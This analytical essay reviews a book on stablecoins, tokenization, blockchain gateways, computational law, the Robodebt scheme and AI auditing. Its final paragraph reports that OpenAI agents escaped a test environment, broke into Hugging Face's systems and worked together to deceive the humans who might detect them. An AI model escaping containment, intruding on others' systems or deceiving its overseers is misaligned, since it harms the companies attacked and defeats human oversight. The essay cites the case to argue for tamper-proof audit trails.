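Lipton and colleagues then sort stablecoins by why holders expect to get their money back. Holders of a claim-based coin, such as their example of Circle's dollar coin USDC, have a legal right to redeem it directly or through an authorized reseller. The issuer of a good-faith coin advertises reserves but promises nothing in its terms. With a technology-based coin, software is supposed to hold the price steady without any institution. DAI users, for instance, must lock up $150 of cryptocurrency for every $100 of coins.

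They also judge four projects by Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which a newcomer starts with customers that established firms neglect and then moves upmarket.

| Project | Verdict in 2020 | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | Disruptive | It served cryptocurrency traders without good access to banks, then attracted larger customers |
| JPM Coin | Sustaining | It makes payments faster for a bank's existing institutional clients |
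| Tradecoin | Disruptive | It aims to revive asset-backed currency and offset reserve currencies |
| Libra | Depends on its launch | It could start with people who have no bank account and expand from there |

The verdict on Tradecoin does not follow from the theory. Lipton, who helped design Tradecoin, and his colleagues cite only the project's ambition and name no neglected group of customers or route upmarket. The verdict on Tether has held up much better. The value of its tokens grew from $4.1 billion in December 2019 to more than $180 billion six years later. In the preprint, Lipton and colleagues also recognized that the issuer profits by keeping the interest on the reserves, which they estimated at $55.8 million a year. Tether reported a profit of about $13 billion for 2024. The doubts they mention about Tether's reserves were also justified, as a US regulator fined the company $41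 million in 2021 for falsely claiming full dollar backing. JPM Coin has stayed with institutional clients, even after JPMorgan moved it onto a public blockchain in 2025.

### What happened to stablecoins

Libra, a coin that Facebook and its partners planned to back with several currencies, never launched. France's finance minister objected that no private company could claim monetary power. The group switched its main plan to single-currency coins, changed the name to Diem, and sold its technology to a small California bank in January 2022. Lipton and colleagues had noted the regulators' hostility, but their verdict depended on which customers Libra pursued first, which turned out to matter less than regulators' permission.

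TerraUSD, a technology-based coin with about $18 billion in circulation, collapsed in May 2022. Its holders could always swap one coin for $1 worth of a sister token, Luna. When Luna traded at $80, each swap created 0.0125 new Luna. As holders rushed to swap their coins, the new Luna drove down its price, so each later swap had to create more. When Luna traded at one cent, each swap created 100 Luna. Both tokens became almost worthless within days.

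Lipton and colleagues chose not to classify coins by collateral because others had already done so. The chapter therefore puts DAI in the same class as TerraUSD, which had almost no collateral, but DAI survived because its collateral was worth more than the coins.

USDC's trouble in March 2023 is better evidence for the book. Circle had $3.3 billion of the coin's roughly $40 billion in reserves at Silicon Valley Bank when that bank failed. Even a total loss would have left about 92 cents per coin, yet the price briefly fell below 88 cents. Holders had a legal right to redeem each coin for a dollar but couldn't do so over the weekend, when banks were closed. The price recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Five years earlier, the article on narrow banks had warned that an issuer's reserves are not always safe in an ordinary bank, because depositors there are unsecured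 creditors.

The US GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, moves issuers partway towards narrow banking. It requires them to hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of coins, in assets such as cash, bank deposits, balances at the Federal Reserve and Treasury securities maturing within 93 days. Issuers must publish what their reserves contain every month. They may not pay holders interest, so the coins compete less with bank deposits. These rules take effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. The Act reduces the risk that hit USDC but doesn't remove it, because issuers can still keep reserves in commercial banks.

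The Act does not change who can get an account at the Fed. In December 2025 the Fed asked for comments on a limited "payment account" that would pay no interest, allow no overdrafts and have a cap on its balance. The account would help an issuer make payments, but the cap would stop a large issuer from keeping all its reserves there. The Bank of England went further in November 2025, proposing that issuers of widely used sterling stablecoins hold at least 40% of their reserves at the central bank and the rest in short-term government debt.

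Tradecoin fits poorly into these laws. The GENIUS Act covers coins that the issuer redeems for a fixed sum of money, which a commodity pool can't promise. The EU's rules on crypto-assets would allow Tradecoin as a coin that follows a basket of assets, but would limit its use as money. An issuer must stop creating more of these coins once people use them for over a million payments a day, worth more than €200 million in total, within a single currency area.

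### Tokens for local projects and the Ethereum study

Chapter 5, "From Securitization to Tokenization", covers tokens that fund investments, including infrastructure. A token is a digital unit that stands for an asset, a claim or a right. With the Ladakh dam's electricity tokens, for example, a household that pays $100 in advance for 1,000 kilowatt-hours in effect lends the project $100 and is repaid in power. The household gains if electricity prices rise and loses if the river runs low or nobody finishes the dam. Recording such claims on a ledger makes them easier to divide and resell, but doesn't make the project more likely to succeed. MIT's press release places the dam in Pakistan, which may be right because the old Ladakh district included Baltistan, which Pakistan controls.

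Chapter 9 looks at whether token trading settles into a stable pattern. In the closest preprint, Somin, Gordon and colleagues (2020), *ERC20 Transactions over Ethereum Blockchain*, study 88,985,493 trades between 17.6 million wallets on the Ethereum blockchain from February 2016 to June 2018. For each day they drew a network of the past week's trades and counted each wallet's trading partners. *Social Signals in the Ethereum Trading Network* (2018) had already reported that these counts follow a power law: the share of wallets with k partners is roughly proportional to k^−γ, so a few wallets have very many. Somin and colleagues found that γ moved up and down over time like a weight on a spring that friction slowly brings to rest:

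γ(t) = γ∞ + A · e^(−ζω₀t) · sin(ω₀√(1−ζ²) · t + φ)

Here γ∞ is the resting value, A the initial size of the swings, ω₀ the natural frequency, ζ the strength of the friction and φ the starting point in the cycle. For the number of wallets each buyer bought from, γ settled towards 2.23, with each swing taking about 346 days. At that value, wallets with ten times as many partners are about 170 times rarer. For the number of wallets each seller sold to, γ settled towards 1.91.

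Fitted to data up to June 2017, the model predicted the next year well for buyers but overestimated γ for sellers. Even the success with buyers is modest, because by the study's fitted values the swings had shrunk to about 0.1 by then. A constant forecast of 2.23 would have come close too, and Somin and colleagues do not compare their forecast with one. The data cover only two or three full swings, which a formula with five adjustable numbers can match fairly easily. A steady pattern of who trades with whom also does not imply steady prices.

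### Connecting ledgers

A dollar coin on one ledger is of little use to a seller who keeps accounts on another. Chapter 12 approaches this problem by analogy with the early internet. Hardjono and colleagues write that the internet's designers wanted communication to survive the loss of individual networks, to support different types of service, and to work across networks that different owners had built in different ways. The designers required only that each network could carry a small packet of data with reasonable reliability. Gateways, computers at the border of each network, passed packets across and hid the network's internal details.

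The 2018 paper left open what the equivalent of the packet should be. Chapter 12 requires at least a common format for transactions and a common minimal set of operations that every ledger can carry out. Gateways would handle the rest of the work of connecting ledgers. For example, if a land deed is recorded on a private ledger that the buyer has no right to read, the ledger's gateway could confirm who owns the deed, with the seller's authorization, without giving the buyer access to the other records.

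The analogy with the internet doesn't extend to moving assets. If a packet goes missing, the sender transmits it again, and the receiver discards any duplicate. Hardjono and colleagues apply the same idea to ledgers. An application that gets no response from one ledger tries the next, and no harm is done if both end up recording the same document. Recording the same payment on both would be a serious problem, so moving money or property requires a guarantee that the asset exists in only one place. The internet never had to provide that guarantee for packets.

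The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, is now working on that guarantee. Hardjono (2020) submitted the gateway design to the IETF as a draft, *An Interoperability Architecture for Blockchain Gateways*. A working group later used a successor to that draft as the starting point for its architecture, according to the group's charter, IETF's *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol*. Hargreaves, Hardjono and colleagues (2026) describe the protocol itself in *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (SATP) Core*.

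To move a bond from ledger A to ledger B, the ledgers' gateways first agree on the terms. Gateway A then locks the bond so that nobody can sell it during the transfer, and sends a signed statement that it has done so. Once both gateways confirm that they are ready, gateway A destroys the bond on ledger A and gateway B creates it on ledger B. If the transfer fails before that point, the bond stays on ledger A.

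The danger comes after A has destroyed the bond and before B has created it. The protocol requires the commitment to hold even if a gateway crashes, but the group has not adopted a separate draft on crash recovery. The protocol also assumes that both gateways are trustworthy, so owners need someone they can sue if a gateway gives false information.

This design requires less of ledgers than chapter 12 does. Only the gateways have to share a message format, and each ledger can record transactions in its own way. This makes adoption easier but gives more power to whoever runs the gateways. In October 2026 the protocol, then in its eighteenth draft, was waiting for the responsible IETF director to advance it. IETF's *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (satp)* page listed the group's architecture and use-case documents at the same stage, and none of the three had been published as a standard or report.

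Chapter 13 covers the identity information that must travel with an asset. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, extended its "travel rule" to exchanges and other firms that handle virtual assets for customers. For transfers above about $1,000, the sending firm must identify the payer and the recipient to the receiving firm. A blockchain address reveals neither the customer's name nor which firm controls it, so firms need a separate network to find each other, prove who they are and exchange these details privately. The chapter covers such a network and the identity systems it would need. The need for one grew when the EU began applying the rule to transfers of any size on 30 December 2024.

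## Writing legal rules as algorithms and auditing AI decisions

The book's last chapter treats law as something people can design and test like any other system. Wladawsky-Berger quotes its premise, "Most laws and regulations are just algorithms that human organizations execute", and its observation that computers now execute some of them. A benefits office, for instance, checks a claimant's income, looks up the rate and works out a payment. The chapter would call this procedure a legal algorithm whether a clerk or a program carries it out. Computational law is the study and practice of expressing, applying and testing law by computer.

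Writing legal rules as algorithms is older than the book. Many tax and welfare schemes from the 1960s onwards would hardly have been possible without computers, according to SCL's *From Algorithmic Law to Automation-friendly Legislation*. Yet after decades of research, the field is still not mainstream. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls tax software the field's clearest success so far, because the inputs are mostly numbers, the reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and every figure links back to a document. When tax software does produce an illegal result, it is usually because someone manipulated how real events were translated into accounting categories, so the result can be illegal even if the program calculates correctly.

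### The five steps

According to AIhub's summary, the chapter proposes building legal algorithms as human-machine systems, in which people and computers work together and designers keep measuring and adjusting the result. It lists five parts that are missing or underdeveloped in current computational law. In *Legal Dynamism* (2022), Pentland and Robert Mahari, then a student at Harvard Law School and MIT, explain each part, using as their main example the rule that banks must report suspicious payments.

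1. Legislators, after public debate, state what the rule should achieve. Here the main goal is to report every payment linked to crime. Secondary goals include low costs, few needless reports and no bias against particular groups.
2. They agree on measures, ideally cheap ones that work in real time. The choice needs public support because a measure can hide a failure. The percentage of a population with access to banking may look healthy while a minority has almost none.
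3. The government tests the rule before it takes effect, for instance in representative communities that consent to a pilot. US states already run a loose version of this experiment when each one adapts a model law from the Uniform Law Commission.
4. Engineers build the system in modules, so that they can trace a fault to one part and improve it. Since people need stable rules, there must be broad agreement beforehand on how far the rule may change.
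5. Agencies, companies and others with relevant data keep auditing the results, and some body has the power to change the rule in response.

Pentland and Mahari's simplest illustration is a speed limit that varies between 70 and 100 km/h based on data about accidents and journey times. Suppose 20,000 drivers a day use a 50-kilometre stretch of road. Lowering the limit from 100 to 70 adds almost 13 minutes to each trip, or nearly 130,000 hours a month across all drivers. If it also prevents one accident a month, legislators have to decide whether that is worth the extra driving time. Data can be used to estimate both effects, but not to decide how many hours of driving an accident is worth. Legislators rarely state such trade-offs today, so this first step is harder than it seems.

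Chapter 10, on trusted data and AI, concerns a similar choice when algorithms judge people. The publisher's description lists accountable algorithms and fairness principles for machine learning. Pentland had already written about these topics with Bruno Lepri, Nuria Oliver and colleagues in *Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* (2018), which reviews technical ways to limit discrimination and make decisions easier to explain. They wanted researchers, officials and citizens to develop and evaluate such systems together.

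Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Imagine an agency that uses an algorithm to flag benefit overpayments in two districts with 1,000 claimants each. The agency has overpaid 100 people in the first district and 200 in the second. In both, the algorithm correctly flags 80% of the overpaid and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | District 1 | District 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overpaid people flagged | 80 | 160 |
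| Correctly paid people flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 67% |

The error rates are equal, yet a flag is much less reliable in the first district. Making flags there as reliable as in the second district would make the error rates unequal. An auditor can report both error rates and reliability but can't say which one the law should equalize.

### Robodebt as a test case

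Robodebt, an Australian debt-collection scheme, is a good test of the five steps, though neither the book nor *Legal Dynamism* applies them to it. Between 2015 and 2019 the country's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two disagreed and the person didn't supply payslips, the agency often spread the annual figure evenly over the year, even though entitlement depended on income in each fortnight.

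In a simplified example, a person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lawfully claims benefit for the next 13, earning nothing. Averaging the $26,000 over 26 fortnights assigns them $1,000 in every jobless fortnight. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the agency correctly paid $600, but the averaged income implies that only $150 was due. Over 13 fortnights, the person appears to owe $5,850 but owes nothing.

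Testing would have been the easiest way to catch this. Officials could have run the averaging rule on a few hundred old cases with complete payslips and compared the results with the payslips. The sample would have needed plenty of people with irregular work, because averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight. A check on annual totals would have missed the error, since the $26,000 was accurate.

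The other steps would have helped to different degrees. If the agency had aimed to collect only genuine debts and measured how many were false, it would have discovered the problem. Under a measure of money recovered, the $5,850 would have counted as a success. Modular design would have let the agency switch off averaging and keep matching records, though it would not have revealed the error. Continuous auditing would have found the error through appeals. From 2017 tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt, but the agency neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped averaging. According to the Federal Court in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

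The royal commission that reported in July 2023 found failures that testing could not have fixed. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention that the scheme needed new legislation, and officials later misled the ombudsman who investigated it. The government would have lacked the legal authority to raise debts on that basis even if every average had been accurate. Officials who disregarded legal advice could also have disregarded a test result. The fifth step therefore works only if the auditor is independent of the agency and free to publish.

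### Objections and the reply

Many legal scholars reject the premise that law is mostly procedure. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that due process requires a responsible person to give reasons in ordinary language. Hildebrandt, in *Code-driven Law*, worries that putting legal norms into code fixes how they will be read in future cases. A judge can fit the words of a statute to a case that nobody foresaw, but a programmer has to pick one reading in advance, which the computer then applies to everyone. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) adds that computers can deliver legal certainty only if people lose the chance to contest the outcome. Like Pentland, however, it favors making policy goals explicit and using them in the automated reasoning.

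Legislators could write the law in a formal language from the start, so that programmers wouldn't have to guess what it means. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) assesses that option against five principles, including legal certainty, clarity and the duty to give reasons. It concludes that, although natural language is bad at describing algorithms, a formal language brings many problems of its own. An obvious one is that most claimants couldn't read the law that governs their benefits.

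Pentland and Mahari offer little on this point. They chose examples in which the facts are already digital and leave little to interpret. An audit might show that a rule gives the wrong result for 3% of people, but none of the five steps provides the hearing that each of those people needs.

Pentland and Mahari are more concerned that a measured goal will displace the law's purpose, because this happens in their own example. Banks file too many reports of suspicious payments, since regulators can punish them for filing too few and have to deal with the excess themselves. Pentland and Mahari would judge the system by its results instead, and one measure they suggest is the fraction of reports that help identify criminal behaviour. Suppose 100 criminal payments pass through each of two banks. One bank reports only the ten most obvious, and all ten prove criminal. The other reports 400 payments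 and catches 80 criminal ones. The first bank scores 100% and the second 20%, although the second caught eight times as many criminal payments.

Pentland and Mahari acknowledge that the crimes that banks miss are hard to count. They propose checking the system against benchmark cases and the past transactions of criminal groups that the police have caught. This would make the measure harder to game, but it tests for known laundering methods, and criminals change their methods. In *The Law and Big Data*, Devins, Felin and colleagues criticize the wider trend towards using data to optimize legal rules. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2021) doubt that machine learning is a general solution for public decisions, because it works from historical examples.

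The reply is stronger on legitimacy. Democratic debate would set the goals, and the rule could change only within agreed limits. Legislatures already do something similar when they let an agency set fees within a range, so a rule that adapts to data need not be undemocratic. But Pentland and Mahari also suggest that a consortium of financial institutions could have the power to change the reporting rules. Those institutions would then be adjusting rules that bind them, and reducing their own compliance costs would be one of the goals.

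Giving notice is harder, because people can obey only rules they can find out about. Pentland and Mahari concede that constantly changing speed limits would confuse drivers, and they expect dynamic rules to suit computers, which can load each update automatically. Roadside signs could show drivers the current limit, but someone who wants to appeal months later needs to know which version of the rule applied at the time and why officials had changed it. Pentland and Mahari leave open the question of such procedural safeguards. Even so, *The Not-So-Pathetic Dot Theory*, in Network Law Review, favors dynamic rules over "future-proof" laws that legislators pass once and expect to stay valid.

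### Pentland's later views on governing AI

Pentland's July 2020 slides listed "Audit and Accountability" among the institutions that a data economy needs. His November 2022 article in *Communications of the ACM*, *Building a New Economy*, discussed how distributed technologies could return more control to users. Within months, the spread of chatbots made auditing more urgent and more difficult.

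Understanding how a model arrived at an output, known as explainability, remains extremely difficult. *Transparency by Design for Large Language Models* (2023), by Mahari and South with Pentland, therefore proposes the more modest goal of auditability, which requires only knowing which records went into the output. In their design, a community keeps its documents in a secure database, and software finds the relevant ones for each question and passes them to the model. The community can then see which records the model was given, and can correct or delete them without retraining the model.

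Such a log can give someone grounds for an appeal. In a Robodebt case, it would have shown an annual tax figure and no payslips. It would not show how the model used those records or how its original training data influenced the answer. Mahari and South acknowledge this and accept that biases from that training could still affect the outcome.

By November 2025 Pentland wanted much broader audits. He told Stanford HAI that AI should have audit trails "just as we have with money", open to everyone, and that whoever sells an AI service should pay for the harm it causes. He preferred this to top-down laws on how people may use AI, and compared it with electricity, where builders who wire a house incorrectly get sued. Liability encourages care, but it applies after the harm is done and depends on victims knowing they have a claim. Many people who received a false Robodebt notice did not know they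 had one, and paid. Public audit trails also conflict with the book's concern for privacy, because a log of individual benefit decisions would reveal claimants' incomes.

Current practice falls well short of continuous public auditing. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord made with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before the standards are set. In the EU, the European Commission has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover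 or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power to evaluate models does not in itself provide a constant flow of data about them. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls for such a flow, with incident reports and performance figures sent to regulators in machine-readable form. It also points out that the EU's AI Act fixes its definition of an AI system and lets officials update only the annexes, which is far from the adaptive design of step four. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that companies will need algorithms to keep their AI systems compliant throughout the systems' life, but add that researchers have yet to specify how those algorithms should behave. There is no sign that the book prompted any of these measures.

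### AI agents

The book does not address AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as placing orders or moving money. Its five steps assume that someone can write down a rule and test it beforehand, but an agent works out its own way to a goal and may do something nobody thought to test.

Two of the book's editors have since worked on part of this problem. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which Tobin South wrote with Hardjono, Mahari, Pentland and others, extends existing login standards so that a person can give an agent a verifiable credential. A bank that receives an instruction can then check which agent sent it, for whom, and within what limits. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), computer logs often record an agent's action as the user's, which makes it hard to establish responsibility afterwards. The credential would solve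 this problem when permission is given, but *Auditable Agents* (2026) objects that it doesn't cover what the agent does next, such as using tools, retrying failed steps or handing work to other agents.

In a June 2026 speech in Tokyo, Pentland named identity, permission and predictability as the three conditions for trusting an agent (Boston Global Forum, *Designing Trust into the Age of AI Agents*, 2026). Credentials help with the first two but do little to make an agent predictable. Pentland has also called for "loyal agents", which would be legally bound to serve their users, as doctors and lawyers are (Secure Talk Podcast, episode notes). This extends the fiduciary duty of chapter 2 from cooperatives to software. Kolt (2026) uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to identify the same problem of loyalty. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring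 and enforcement will work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

Pentland (2026), in *Trusted AI*, wants to start with AI agents in trade and finance. He joined a group of academics working out the details of a US-China agreement on making these agents trustworthy, so that they do not cause bank runs or market collapses. He considers this easier than aligning AI with human values, because centuries of practice have produced general agreement on how trade and finance should work.

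That agreement makes the goals easier to state, but an agent may still pursue its task by forbidden means. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* recounts how OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of them worked together over an extended period and took steps to deceive the humans who might detect them. An audit trail is useful against such agents only if they can't alter it or bypass the systems that keep it.
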